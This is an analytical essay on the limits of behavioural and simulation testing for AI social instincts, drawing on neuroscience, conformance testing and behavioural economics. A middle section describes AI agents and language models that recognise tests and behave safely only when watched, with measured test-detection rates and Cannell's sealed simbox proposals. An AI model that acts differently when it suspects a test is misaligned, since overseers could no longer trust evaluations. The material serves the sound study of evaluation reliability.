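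*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) gives a general reason for this result. A neural circuit has many more adjustable properties than its output has features, so many different circuits must produce much the same output. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes another set of model circuits with closely matched pyloric rhythms, in which seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

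Models show which circuits would work, but not which ones animals have. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich challenged the conclusion that real circuits vary so much, and discussed whether a database of simulations is a suitable way to find out how much they vary. Measurements in animals support a more modest version of that conclusion. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (2023) reports that when researchers measured conductances and ion channel gene expression in single identified neurons, each parameter varied two- to sixfold between animals.

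### Heating the circuit

The crab *Cancer borealis* lives in Atlantic waters that can range from about 8 to 24°C. Heat speeds up every process in a neuron, but by different amounts. The Q10 of a process is the factor by which it increases when the temperature rises by 10°C. Suppose a conductance has a Q10 of 1.5 and the rate at which a channel opens has a Q10 of 3. The ratio of the opening rate to the conductance then doubles between 11 and 21°C, and by 31°C it has quadrupled.

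Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept 32 crabs in water at 7, 11 or 19°C for at least three weeks. They removed the stomach's nervous system and recorded its rhythm in a dish while heating it from 7 to 31°C in steps of 4°C. Up to 23°C, the circuits behaved much alike. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.73 to 2.79 cycles per second in crabs from the coldest water and from 0.63 to 3.03 in crabs from the warmest. The cells kept firing in the same order and at nearly the same points in the cycle.

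Above 23°C, the circuits behaved differently from one another. In some, the LP neuron went quiet while the others kept bursting. In others, PD and LP both fell silent and PY fired continuously. Some switched between a normal rhythm and a disrupted one, and a few kept a normal rhythm all the way to 31°C. Every circuit in the data recovered when cooled to 11°C, so the heat had not destroyed the cells. The researchers heated one circuit to 31°C twice, and it failed in much the same way both times.

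The water a crab had lived in also mattered mainly at high temperatures. At 31°C, circuits from the coldest water had a significantly less regular rhythm than those from warmer water. Between 7 and 23°C, the groups differed only slightly in the timing of a few bursts. Someone testing only in that range would have had little reason to suspect that the crabs' histories had changed their circuits.

Tang and colleagues argue that circuits with similar parameters would fail in much the same way, so different failures suggest different parameters. They recorded only the rhythms, so they inferred the differences in parameters rather than measuring them.

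Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, did a similar experiment on the pacemaker alone, using a drug to block its main input from the other cells. At moderate temperatures, they could not distinguish its speed from the whole circuit's, but they compared only 14 isolated pacemakers with 15 whole circuits and could have missed a small difference. When they raised the temperature further, three of the 14 pacemakers kept speeding up, four levelled off or slowed down, and seven stopped. Some of the seven faded gradually, while others switched abruptly between full activity and silence.

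They then used a simple mathematical model of the pacemaker to see how large the hidden differences need to be. They drew 15 versions at random, with each of three conductances within 7.5% of a reference value at 11°C. All 15 behaved similarly near 11°C but diverged widely when heated. The way a model failed depended on its exact settings at 11°C.

*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* (Alonso and Marder, 2020) used only models. The researchers added temperature to the three-cell network that Prinz and colleagues had used, and found 36 versions that kept a normal rhythm from 10 to 25°C. The balance of electrical currents differed between these networks. It also changed with temperature within each network, so a current needed to end a burst at 10°C might not end it at 25°C. When the researchers heated the networks further, different currents were active as the networks failed.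 Deleting a current could have different effects at different temperatures, so even removing part of a circuit may give a misleading answer if it is tested under only one set of conditions.

A published review of *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* called the idea that Q10 values vary between individuals a "critical yet dubious assumption". Rinberg and colleagues did not need it for their 15 models, which all had the same Q10 values and differed only in their conductances. Those differences were hidden at 11°C but were enough to make the models diverge at other temperatures.

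### Modulators and acidity

Neuromodulators, chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, can also reveal these differences. In *Circuit robustness to temperature perturbation is altered by neuromodulators*, Haddad and Marder (2017) cut off the nerve inputs that normally supply these chemicals to the crab circuit, and the rhythm became less stable. Adding oxotremorine or proctolin made the circuit better at withstanding heat, while serotonin made it worse. Circuit stability varied considerably among the crabs.

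Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated crab circuits in normal, acid and alkaline conditions. Changing the acidity made only minor differences to the rhythm until the temperature was close to the point of failure, but the rhythm broke down at lower temperatures in acid and alkaline conditions than in normal ones. A tester would therefore have had to change both acidity and temperature to find this weakness, because changing the acidity alone at 11°C had very little effect.

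### Why a gosling follows its mother

Many social instincts, unlike a stomach rhythm, have to pick out something in the world. For example, a young goose follows its mother. It could have an innate picture of what a goose looks like, or follow whatever suitable object it sees soon after hatching. In nature, that object is almost always its mother, so both rules produce the same behaviour.

Experimenters separated the rules by taking the mother away. Goslings then followed something else, most famously the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes puts the critical period for this process, called filial imprinting, at 13 to 16 hours after hatching. He notes that goslings will imprint even on boots and boxes, which an innate picture of a goose cannot explain.

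Byrnes uses imprinting as an exercise in writing a specification. In his version, a crude detector in the gosling's brainstem responds to anything roughly like a mother. During the critical period, this signal trains a predictor to recognise that object. The predictor then stops learning permanently, and innate circuits reward the gosling for being near whatever the predictor recognises. Byrnes considers this plausible but says he has not read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

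The boot experiment cannot confirm this specification, because its result also fits a rival in which the predictor never stops learning. The table shows what a gosling would end up following under each rule.

| The gosling's early life | Innate picture of a goose | Learns only in the critical period | Never stops learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always with its mother | Mother | Mother | Mother |
| With a boot during the critical period, then with its mother | Mother | Boot | Mother, eventually |
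| With its mother during the critical period, then with a boot | Mother | Mother | Boot, eventually |

The experimenter can separate the two learning rules only by changing the gosling's companion after the critical period. Chicks in later experiments sometimes switched to a new object after enough time with it, although Lorenz had thought imprinting was permanent. A complete specification may therefore need a rule between those in the last two columns.

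### How people recognise their siblings

People tend to help their brothers and sisters, and most find the idea of sex with them repellent. These reactions could depend on detecting genetic relatives or the people one lived with as a child. In an ordinary family, these are the same people.

Under two customs, unrelated children grew up together. Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective farming communities, raised children in small groups. In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl and raised her with the son she would later marry in what is called a minor marriage. Researchers found that people from the same kibbutz group rarely married each other. Minor marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages between people who first met when they were older. Both results suggest that growing up together can produce an aversion between unrelated people.

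But other explanations are possible. Young people from a kibbutz met many outsiders during military service, and their own group offered few possible partners. In interviews, some also remembered being attracted to members of their group. In Taiwan, an adopted bride often had a low position in the household, which could make the marriage unhappy whatever the couple had felt as children.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides studied ordinary siblings in 2007, so their evidence does not depend on either custom. They asked adults how long they had lived with a sibling as children, how much they helped that sibling, and how they felt about sibling incest. Among people who had not seen their mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which includes all younger siblings, those who had lived with the sibling longer reported helping more and feeling a stronger aversion to incest. Among older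 siblings who had seen this, how long they had lived together made little difference.

If this is right, a specification based only on living together would fit younger siblings but not older ones. The data are self-reported, and nobody assigned siblings to homes at random, so other differences between families could explain some of the result. Even so, the study shows how a test designed to choose between two rules can point to a third that neither side had specified.

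A simulation in which every agent grows up with its biological parents and siblings could not distinguish between these rules. The tester would have to add adoptions, separations and large age gaps, and would have to suspect beforehand that these mattered.

### Limits of the comparison

A crab's stomach circuit is not a reward function, and it does not choose between actions or learn from their results. The networks that Prinz and colleagues compared also had the same wiring plan and differed only in their settings, so they resemble two versions of Byrnes's compassion/spite circuit that weight arousal differently. Candidates S and A differ more fundamentally, because one rewards the partner's benefit and the other rewards being seen. Imprinting and sibling recognition come closer to this kind of difference, but they mostly concern whom an instinct applies to, not what it rewards.

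Evolution has also had a very long time to shape these circuits for the conditions crabs normally face. A crab whose rhythm failed at 15°C would have trouble digesting its food, but natural selection would have had little effect on how the circuit behaves at 31°C. O'Leary and Marder (2016) describe the temperature sensitivities of the individual currents as "not tuned", so if selection acted, it presumably acted on the circuit as a whole. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggest that an animal may regulate the whole network's performance and let individual synapses vary. A tester who keeps only the specifications that behave like humans would likewise be selecting by output and within a limited range.

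Crabs do not need identical circuits to survive ordinary changes in temperature. Similarly, a designer would not need the exact human specification if the agent never left the conditions in which the candidates agree. Outside those conditions, however, the agent's failures might be harder to notice than a crab circuit's. When a circuit overheats, its rhythm visibly breaks down, but the CoinRun agent still moved skilfully through the altered levels, and only someone who knew it was supposed to collect the coin would have noticed the failure.

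## Why more testing does not close the gap

A tester could respond to the crab experiments by adding worlds, running them for longer or including harsher conditions. Each addition may rule out a candidate that had passed until then. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s, asking how much someone can learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching what it does, without opening it.

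### Testing a machine from the outside

The usual model in conformance testing is the finite state machine, which has a fixed set of internal states. Each input produces an output and may move the machine to a different state. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives the example of a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing the bar lets someone through only if it is unlocked.

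Edward Moore showed in 1956 that if the number of states in a machine is unknown, no finite list of tests can guarantee that it behaves like the specification in every possible case. For any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently in untested cases. For example, if the longest test has 1,000 inputs, a turnstile that works correctly for the first 1,000 inputs and then lets everyone in free will pass every test.

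The tester can do much better with a limit on the number of states. Vasilevskii and, in 1978, Chow independently found the W-method, a way to write complete and fairly short lists of tests. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) summarises the guarantee that if a machine passes and has no more states than its specification, it matches the specification on all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

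It grows very quickly, however, if the machine may have more states than the specification. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as roughly proportional to

(states in the specification)² × (possible inputs)^(extra states + 1)

With 10 possible inputs and 6 extra states, the second factor is 10⁷, or ten million.

A combination lock, an example that goes back to Moore, shows where the ten million comes from. Suppose the specification describes a dummy safe with ten buttons that never opens, which needs only one state. A real safe that opens after a secret seven-digit code needs seven states, because it has to keep track of how many digits of the code, from zero to six, have just been entered in order. The two safes behave identically until someone enters the whole code, and there are ten million possible codes. At one code per second,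 trying them all takes 116 days. With an eighth digit, it takes more than three years.

For a social agent, we can replace the buttons with ten kinds of event, such as a gift, an insult or a friend's illness. The agent might be kind unless seven particular events happen in a particular order. Such an agent is contrived, but a grudge is a milder example, because it depends on what happened between two people, sometimes years ago. Byrnes's friend/enemy parameter might depend on such a history.

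A social agent can also have an enormous number of states. Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume that a machine has only a few extra states, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. An agent that remembers just 20 yes-or-no facts about its companions can be in more than a million states. The tester can read the agent's reward function, which people wrote, but the agent learns its memories, predictors and values.

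Vaandrager and Melse suggest the more realistic assumption that all of a machine's states lie within a few steps of situations the specification already covers. They prove that, under this assumption, the W-method and several related methods find every fault, even in very large machines. For the dummy safe, trying all 1,000 sequences of three buttons rules out any faulty machine with two extra states. By their result, these tests also rule out any faulty machine whose states all lie within two presses of the start, which can have up to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 states. A tester of social instincts could use the same idea if strange behaviour always appeared soon after some ordinary situation. This might work for an agent that turns cruel after one quarrel, but not for one whose resentment builds up over years.

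### How much a clean record is worth

Social agents act partly at random, so testers have to repeat each test and count failures. If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So testers who see no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, meaning that any higher rate would have produced at least one failure at least 95% of the time.

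After 100,000 clean episodes, the limit on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If the agent then makes a billion decisions, up to 30,000 failures are compatible with its perfect record. To bring that maximum down to one, the testers would need three billion clean episodes, three times the number of decisions they want to vouch for. Whether 30,000 failures would be acceptable depends on what they are. Most societies could tolerate 30,000 unkind remarks, but even one successful seizure of power might be unacceptable.

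The calculation assumes that the episodes are independent, which is hard to achieve with agents that grow up. If the 100,000 episodes come from 50 agents, each with its own upbringing, they provide plenty of information about those 50 agents but much less about a new agent. If all 50 turned out well, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of upbringings produce a bad agent.

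The limit also holds only if deployment brings the same mix of situations as the test. Suppose an agent behaves badly whenever it has complete power over somebody, and only then. If each test episode has a 1 in 100,000 chance of involving such power, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 episodes will include no such case, and so no failures. The agent's failure rate in testing, 1 in 100,000, is within the limit the testers calculated. But if one decision in 100 involves such power after deployment, the agent will fail about ten million times in a billion decisions.

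### What no simulation can include

A simulation of any length can show only how an agent behaves with the abilities it has at the time. After the test, the agent may learn more, or its designers may enlarge it. Byrnes points out that someone could build an AI with ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human brain. He sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people, and even if there were a firm one, he would hesitate to extrapolate it far beyond the human range. Testers can test each stronger version again, but they cannot test an ability before some agent has it.

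An agent made king in a simulation has no power over real people. Its subjects are programs that resist, flatter or rebel only in ways that their code and their own learning allow. Real people might be easier to deceive or quicker to rebel. The tester could find out by giving an untested agent real power, but the simulation was meant to avoid that.

Slow changes are also easy to miss. Suppose an agent's concern for others fades by 1% a year. After two simulated years, it is still at 98%, and a tester would need a lot of data to notice the change. After 50 years, it is at 61%. Running the simulation faster than real time helps, but the agents must then think faster too, which takes more computing power.

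Human society may be the hardest thing to include, because the simulated people would have to behave like real ones. To build them, the tester would need a correct specification of human social instincts, which is what the test is supposed to find. The tester could instead fill each world with agents that run the candidate under test, but then S-agents and A-agents would grow up in different societies and the comparison would no longer be fair. Scripted characters would give every candidate the same society, but they can't respond sensibly to anything their scripts don't cover.

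Real people would also respond to the AIs. Byrnes thinks charming AIs might lead to a movement demanding rights and independence for them. He also expects competition to pressure developers to replace generous AIs with selfish ones. If they did, the specification in use would no longer be the one that passed the test.

### Agents that recognise a test

So far, the agent has not known that it was being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies agents that may notice that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The agent's policy can depend on a signal that tends to differ between tests and deployment, such as the wording of its instructions. This can happen without the agent understanding what a test is, because it may simply have learned to behave in a certain way when a certain cue is present.

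Santos-Grueiro defines an indistinguishability set as the set of all hypotheses about the agent that would produce the same distribution of test records as the true hypothesis. If S is the true account of the token-giver and someone sees every gift, the set also contains A, P and M.

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, makes three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
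- The agent's policy can depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
- There are two hypotheses whose policies agree in all the observed situations but differ in others.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test limited to those situations can tell the two hypotheses apart. The probability of any test record depends on what the tester does and on how likely the agent is to take each recorded action. The agent's action probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, so every record is equally likely under both.

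The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility theorem. Its practical importance depends on how easily such pairs arise. The token-givers suggest that they arise easily, since S and A each take one line to write down and agree wherever somebody is watching. Requiring simple specifications would therefore not eliminate such pairs. A tester with a short list of candidates can check every pair on the list and choose situations that separate them, but cannot do this for candidates that nobody has thought of.

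S and A also satisfy the theorem's conclusion without recognising tests. Recognition matters because a bad candidate that recognises tests can pass even a better test. Adding private rooms exposes an ordinary A-agent, but an A-agent that suspects a hidden tester will pass in any number of them as long as they look simulated.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how differently an agent can behave in tests and in deployment. It depends on the mutual information I between what the agent observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal. If tests and deployment are equally likely, then

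difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × I)

Here the difference is the total variation distance from the first section, and I is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. If the agent's observations reveal nothing about whether it is in the simulation or the real world, I is 0 and its overall behaviour must be the same in both. If they reveal everything, I is 0.69 and the formula sets no limit. To guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point, a tester would have to keep I below 0.00005, which is less than 0.01% of 0.69. The simulation would have to resemble the real world in almost everything the agent can see.

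### A bridge with guardrails

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a 10-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the test but appear only half the time in deployment, where the lava is just as deadly. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A second aims to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and takes the safe path when it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise.

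Each agent went through 100,000 simulated episodes under both conditions.

| | Fails in the test | Fails in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that takes shortcuts without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The dangerous agent did very slightly better in the test, so a tester who picked the agent with fewer failures would have picked the wrong one. The formula gives a rough idea of how much the guardrails reveal. If we treat them as a single yes-or-no signal, I is 0.216 and the two behaviours can differ by at most 66 percentage points. The actual gap in failures was 48 percentage points.

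Removing the guardrails from some test layouts would have exposed the second agent immediately. But the tester would have had to realise that the guardrails mattered, or vary the layouts enough to remove them by chance. Santos-Grueiro wrote both agents' rules by hand, so the example shows that such a pair can exist but not how often training would produce one.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to follow one rule when its instructions included a test announcement and another when they included a deployment announcement. The model did this perfectly on new prompts but mostly failed when the announcements were reworded.

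### How well current models recognise tests

Language models do not have Byrnes's social instincts, but they are the only AI systems in which researchers have measured the ability to recognise tests in any detail. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models to tell the two kinds apart, using the questions that worked best for each model. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more like a test than a randomly chosen record of real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

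A model with a score of 0.76 could make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in real use by at least 31 percentage points, just by acting on its guesses about whether it is in a test. With a score of 0.89, it could make them differ by at least 53 points. These figures are what would be possible on the records that Li and colleagues used. The models were reading finished records and answering a direct question, whereas a model in the middle of a task may never consider whether it is in a test.

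Part of this apparent ability to recognise tests may also come from irrelevant cues. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's records of real use, and all six rated records written by Claude models as less test-like than those written by other models. Which model had written a record explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, although it should have explained none. They developed a correction for this and applied it to their main results.

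Another approach is to look for models that mention the possibility of a test while reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam, a newer model, made such remarks about as often in safety tests as in real use, except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. But Beam's developer cautions that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it.

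Current models commonly recognise tests, but the effect on their behaviour seems to vary a lot between models and tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between settings. It also cites work in which voiced suspicions had little effect on behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) mentions contrary evidence from tests for covert misbehaviour, where explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce the misbehaviour and removing that reasoning could increase it.

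Developers can make tests harder to recognise. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Some researchers replay real conversations up to a certain point and let the new model continue. Models then suspect a test about as often as they do in real use. Testers of social instincts can't use this method on the first agent of its kind, because nobody has records of such agents living among people.

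### Worlds without the idea of a simulation

Language models recognise tests partly because they have read so much about AI, but an agent that grows up in a simulated world need not know that computers exist. Jake Cannell's LessWrong post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022) proposes testing human-like AI in sealed simulations, which he calls simboxes. His agents would start out wanting to increase their own influence over the future, and as they matured they would come to want to increase the influence of others. These motives differ from Byrnes's specification, but the testing method would work for any set of instincts.

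Cannell's agents would be born and die in the simulation. Very little information would pass between the simulation and the outside, in some cases only a score. The worlds would be historical or fantasy settings with primitive technology, where magic would replace modern inventions, including nuclear weapons. A good test world would let an agent grow up, gain power on a scale that the simpler simulations leave out, and then either destroy the world or save it.

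Cannell gives two reasons for keeping the agents ignorant. The first is that a somewhat superhuman agent that had read much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation could be hard to contain. The second, which he considers more important, is that this knowledge could spoil the test. He doesn't expect the agents to work out that they are in a simulation, because they would lack even the words for computation and simulation. He thinks intelligence would not help much, because what a mind can achieve depends on what it has learned. For example, a genius born in a village in 400 BCE might have become another Plato but would more likely have become a farmer.

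Cannell is more worried about religion. An agent that believes its life is a test, with a reward in the afterlife, has a selfish reason to be good, so the tester could not tell whether it cares about anyone. Suppose an agent with the pride candidate, P, imagines the approval of a god who sees everything, and values it as much as the approval of a real onlooker. The agent will then give its token away 88.1% of the time even when it is alone, exactly like an S-agent. Inspecting the agents' minds could reveal the difference, but Cannell thinks doing this for every important decision may take too many resources. He would rather design worlds without divine judgement, or with gods who judge people by arbitrary rules that have little to do with kindness. He admits that human history is not encouraging, since people have often come to believe in some kind of judgement after death.

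A reviewer on the same site, in *review love in a simbox*, suspects that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people, and that religions of this kind probably need larger populations than a simulation can support. The first objection carries less weight for agents with human social instincts, because the aim is for them to resemble people closely.

The reviewer mainly worries about how much compute a realistic enough society would take. A small village may be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but not to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell replies that simple background characters need very little compute and that games already contain vast worlds. Most of the compute goes to the intelligent agents, and he expects developers to train large numbers of them in parallel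 anyway. He agrees that the test needs enough companions of sufficient quality.

He estimates that 1,000 graphics processors could run 100 to 1,000 agents at real-time speed or faster, but only if the agents share most of their skills, concepts and memories. These agents would not be independent examples of an upbringing, so a tester might learn little more about the next upbringing from a thousand of them than from a handful.

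The reviewer also expects agents with human-like altruism to combine real concern for others with a drive to signal virtue, which looks like concern. This is the difference between S and A again, and sealing the simulation does not remove it. The reviewer therefore thinks it is important to examine the agents' internal states too. In their discussion, Cannell argues that a kind agent might conquer its world to stop an unkind one, so the real test is what it does afterwards.

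Sealing may also make the tested agent less like the deployed one. Cannell wants to test designs rather than individual agents, and expects developers to finish with one more training run outside the simulation. The deployed agent would therefore have the same innate instincts as the agents that passed, but a different upbringing, and it would know about computers, AI and testing, which the simulation would have kept from the earlier agents. Tests on agents without this knowledge can show what a design does with power, but not how it behaves once it can consider whether it is being watched.

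Byrnes includes sandbox testing in a list of popular "why don't we just…" answers to AI safety, which he thinks contain some truth but depend on unsolved problems. He hopes such tests will help, but doubts that they would suffice even alongside methods for examining an AI's internals. His doubts concern how to infer the AI's behaviour from the evidence. If an AI were within the human range in every respect, we could expect it to behave as people do, but he thinks it almost certainly won't be. It probably won't grow up with a human body in a human community, it may be far more intelligent than any person, and its designers will probably have copied only part of the human circuitry. He suggests that they might realistically hope to understand the 20% of it that accounts for 80% of our social behaviour.

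Byrnes therefore wants a detailed theory of how innate instincts and life experience together produce moral intuitions, which he compares to a textbook that nobody has written yet. With such a theory, designers could work out which features of an upbringing matter and choose them deliberately. Cannell calls perfect alignment "a fool's errand" and would be satisfied with an AI as good as the most altruistic people. But his method still depends on the expectation that an agent who is kind in a world of magic will also be kind in a world of computers. Growing up among wizards takes an agent even further from the human range, so the tester would need some of Byrnes's theory to know whether that expectation is justified.

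## What a match with human behaviour can and cannot show

Testers cannot cover every situation in a simulation, so they might also compare a candidate's agents with people, the only known example of the instincts that Byrnes wants to copy. Behaving just like people seems to be the most important test, but how much passing it supports a candidate depends on which other candidates would also pass.

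### When a good fit is informative

Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticised psychologists for treating a close fit to data as support for theories with adjustable settings. A close fit does not show how many possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those results, or whether any of them was likely.

Suppose one theory predicts that 60 to 70% of people will share some money, and another has enough adjustable settings to fit any rate from 0 to 100%. If an experiment finds that 65% share, the result fits both theories equally well. But if every rate in each theory's range was considered equally likely beforehand, the result was ten times as probable under the first theory as under the second, so it should raise the odds of the first against the second tenfold.

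The size of the experiment matters too. If 13 of 20 people shared, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82%, so the data would not rule out a third theory that predicts 50%. If 1,300 of 2,000 people shared, the range would shrink to about 63 to 67%, which would rule out the third theory.

Roberts and Pashler knew of no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three examples from outside psychology showed good practice, because everyone could see which data would have contradicted those theories. They found various flaws in the three from psychology. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, accepts their main point and calls a test strong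 if the theory might plausibly have failed it.

Matching much of everyday social life is a weak test by this standard, because nearly any reasonable set of social instincts will produce agents that seek company, prefer friends to strangers and avoid people who hurt them. The pride candidate from the token example has the other weakness, since its adjustable setting lets it fit a wide range of results.

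### Model recovery

A tester can check whether an experiment could tell the candidates apart before collecting any human data. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe a method for this, called model recovery, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. It requires each candidate to be a model that assigns a probability to every possible choice.

1. Pick one model, choose values for its adjustable settings, and let it generate made-up data for the planned experiment.
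2. Fit every model to these data, including the one that produced them, by finding the settings that make the recorded choices most probable.
3. Give each model a score that rewards a good fit and penalises adjustable settings, and note which model wins.
4. Repeat this many times for every model, and put the results in a table that shows how often data from each model lead to a win for each of the others.

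Wilson and Collins use a confusion matrix to show how often each model best fits the data simulated from each of the models. If the experiment works perfectly, each model is the best fit only for the data it generated.

The penalty in the third step prevents models from winning through flexibility alone. Wilson and Collins mention the extreme case of a model with one setting per choice, which fits perfectly because it simply records what the person did, much like a reward function that only lists typical behaviour. They use a common score, the Bayesian information criterion:

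BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + (number of settings) × ln(number of choices)

Under the Bayesian information criterion, the model with the lowest score is preferred. With 1,000 choices, the penalty for each extra setting is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9, so an extra setting improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5.

Wilson and Collins compared five models of how people choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The first model chooses at random, perhaps with a bias towards one machine. The second mostly stays with a machine that has just paid and switches after a loss. The third learns the value of each machine, the fourth tends to repeat its recent choices whatever they earned, and the fifth combines learning with repetition. The researchers simulated each model 100 times, with 1,000 choices each time.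 When the choices were quite random, the last three models were hard to tell apart. With less random choices, the same experiment separated the models much better. An experiment may therefore distinguish the models in one group of people but not in another whose choices are noisier.

In the table's noisier case, the random model won every time it had produced the data, while the fifth model won on only 30% of its own data sets. Yet if the random model wins on real data, the probability that it produced them is only 54%, assuming that all five models were equally likely beforehand. The random model also wins on about a fifth of the data sets from the other four, because their noisy choices can look random. The fifth model hardly ever wins on data from another model, so if it wins, the probability that it produced the data is 97% under the same assumption.

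Some researchers now do this check routinely. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* reports a 12-by-12 table for 12 models of how people revise their beliefs. Nearly all of them recovered well, including the two most important to the study.

Model recovery cannot show whether the true model is among the candidates. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating the best-fitting model to see whether it reproduces the main features of the data. In an example they describe from Palminteri and colleagues, a simulated learner chose between a good option and a bad one, which sometimes swapped. A model that only repeated earlier choices fitted the learner better than one that reacted to wins and losses, because the learner usually repeated its choices. But when the researchers simulated the repeating model, it never switched after a swap, because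 it ignored rewards. A model that assumes people treat their friends today as they did yesterday would likewise fit most records of friendship very well, even though it contains no compassion.

For social instincts, the method would take a lot of computation because each candidate has to go through a simulated upbringing before it produces any data. Trying 200 combinations of settings for each of five candidates, with 100 upbringings per combination, would take 100,000 upbringings. Starting with a small experiment where researchers can work out the candidates' predictions by hand would take much less computation.

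### Two motives for giving in the dictator game

Economists use the dictator game to study generosity. An experimenter gives one participant, the dictator, money to divide with an anonymous stranger. The stranger has to accept the division and cannot punish the dictator, and the two never play again. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but dictators give away 20 to 30% on average.

They may care how the receiver does, or they may not want the receiver to think badly of them. Each motive can be written as a model. In the first, which simplifies a well-known economic theory, a dictator who keeps more than the receiver gets dislikes the gap:

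worth = own money − b × (own money − receiver's money)

The second comes from Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006), in *What you don't know won't hurt me*, who adapted it from work on tipping:

worth = own money − α × |amount expected − amount given|

Here the amount expected is what the dictator thinks the receiver expects to get. Suppose it is $5 out of $10. The first model then predicts that the dictator gives $5 if b is above 0.5 and nothing if b is below 0.5. The second makes the same predictions for α above and below 1. Both models have a single setting and can produce the same two choices, so model recovery in this game would end in a tie, however many people took part.

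Dana and colleagues separated the motives by giving dictators the option to leave the game. In their first study, 40 dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decided how to divide $10. Before the receivers had heard anything about the game, each dictator could take $9 instead and leave. The receiver would then get nothing and never know that there had been a game. Someone who cares only about how much money each person gets should refuse, because a selfish dictator could keep all $10 and a generous one could keep $9 and give the receiver $1.

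Their second study repeated this and added a private version of the game. In that version, receivers got any gift as an unexplained extra payment for an earlier task, so they expected nothing, whatever the dictator did. The two models make different predictions in these situations.

| Situation | Dislikes being ahead (b = 0.6) | Wants to meet expectations (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | Gives $5 | Gives $5 |
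| Ordinary game, with $9 to leave | Stays (worth 5, against 3.6 for leaving) | Leaves (worth 9, against 5 for staying) |
| Private game | Gives $5 | Gives nothing |
| Private game, with $9 to leave | Stays | Stays (worth 10, against 9 for leaving) |

The people in the experiments did the following:

| Study | Dictators | First chose to give something | Took the $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, ordinary game | 40 | 27 (68%) | 11 (28%) |
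| Study 2, ordinary game | 21 | 16 (76%) | 9 (43%) |
| Study 2, private game | 24 | 13 (54%) | 1 (4%) |

Neither model can account for every dictator's choice. In the ordinary game, 20 of 61 dictators paid a dollar to leave, which the first model never produces at any value of b. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave money to someone who expected none, which the second model never produces. Of the 43 dictators who had first decided to give something in the ordinary game, 17 took the $9 and left the receiver with nothing. In 2014, Cain and colleagues estimated that about half of all sharing, mostly in dictator games, is reluctant in this way.

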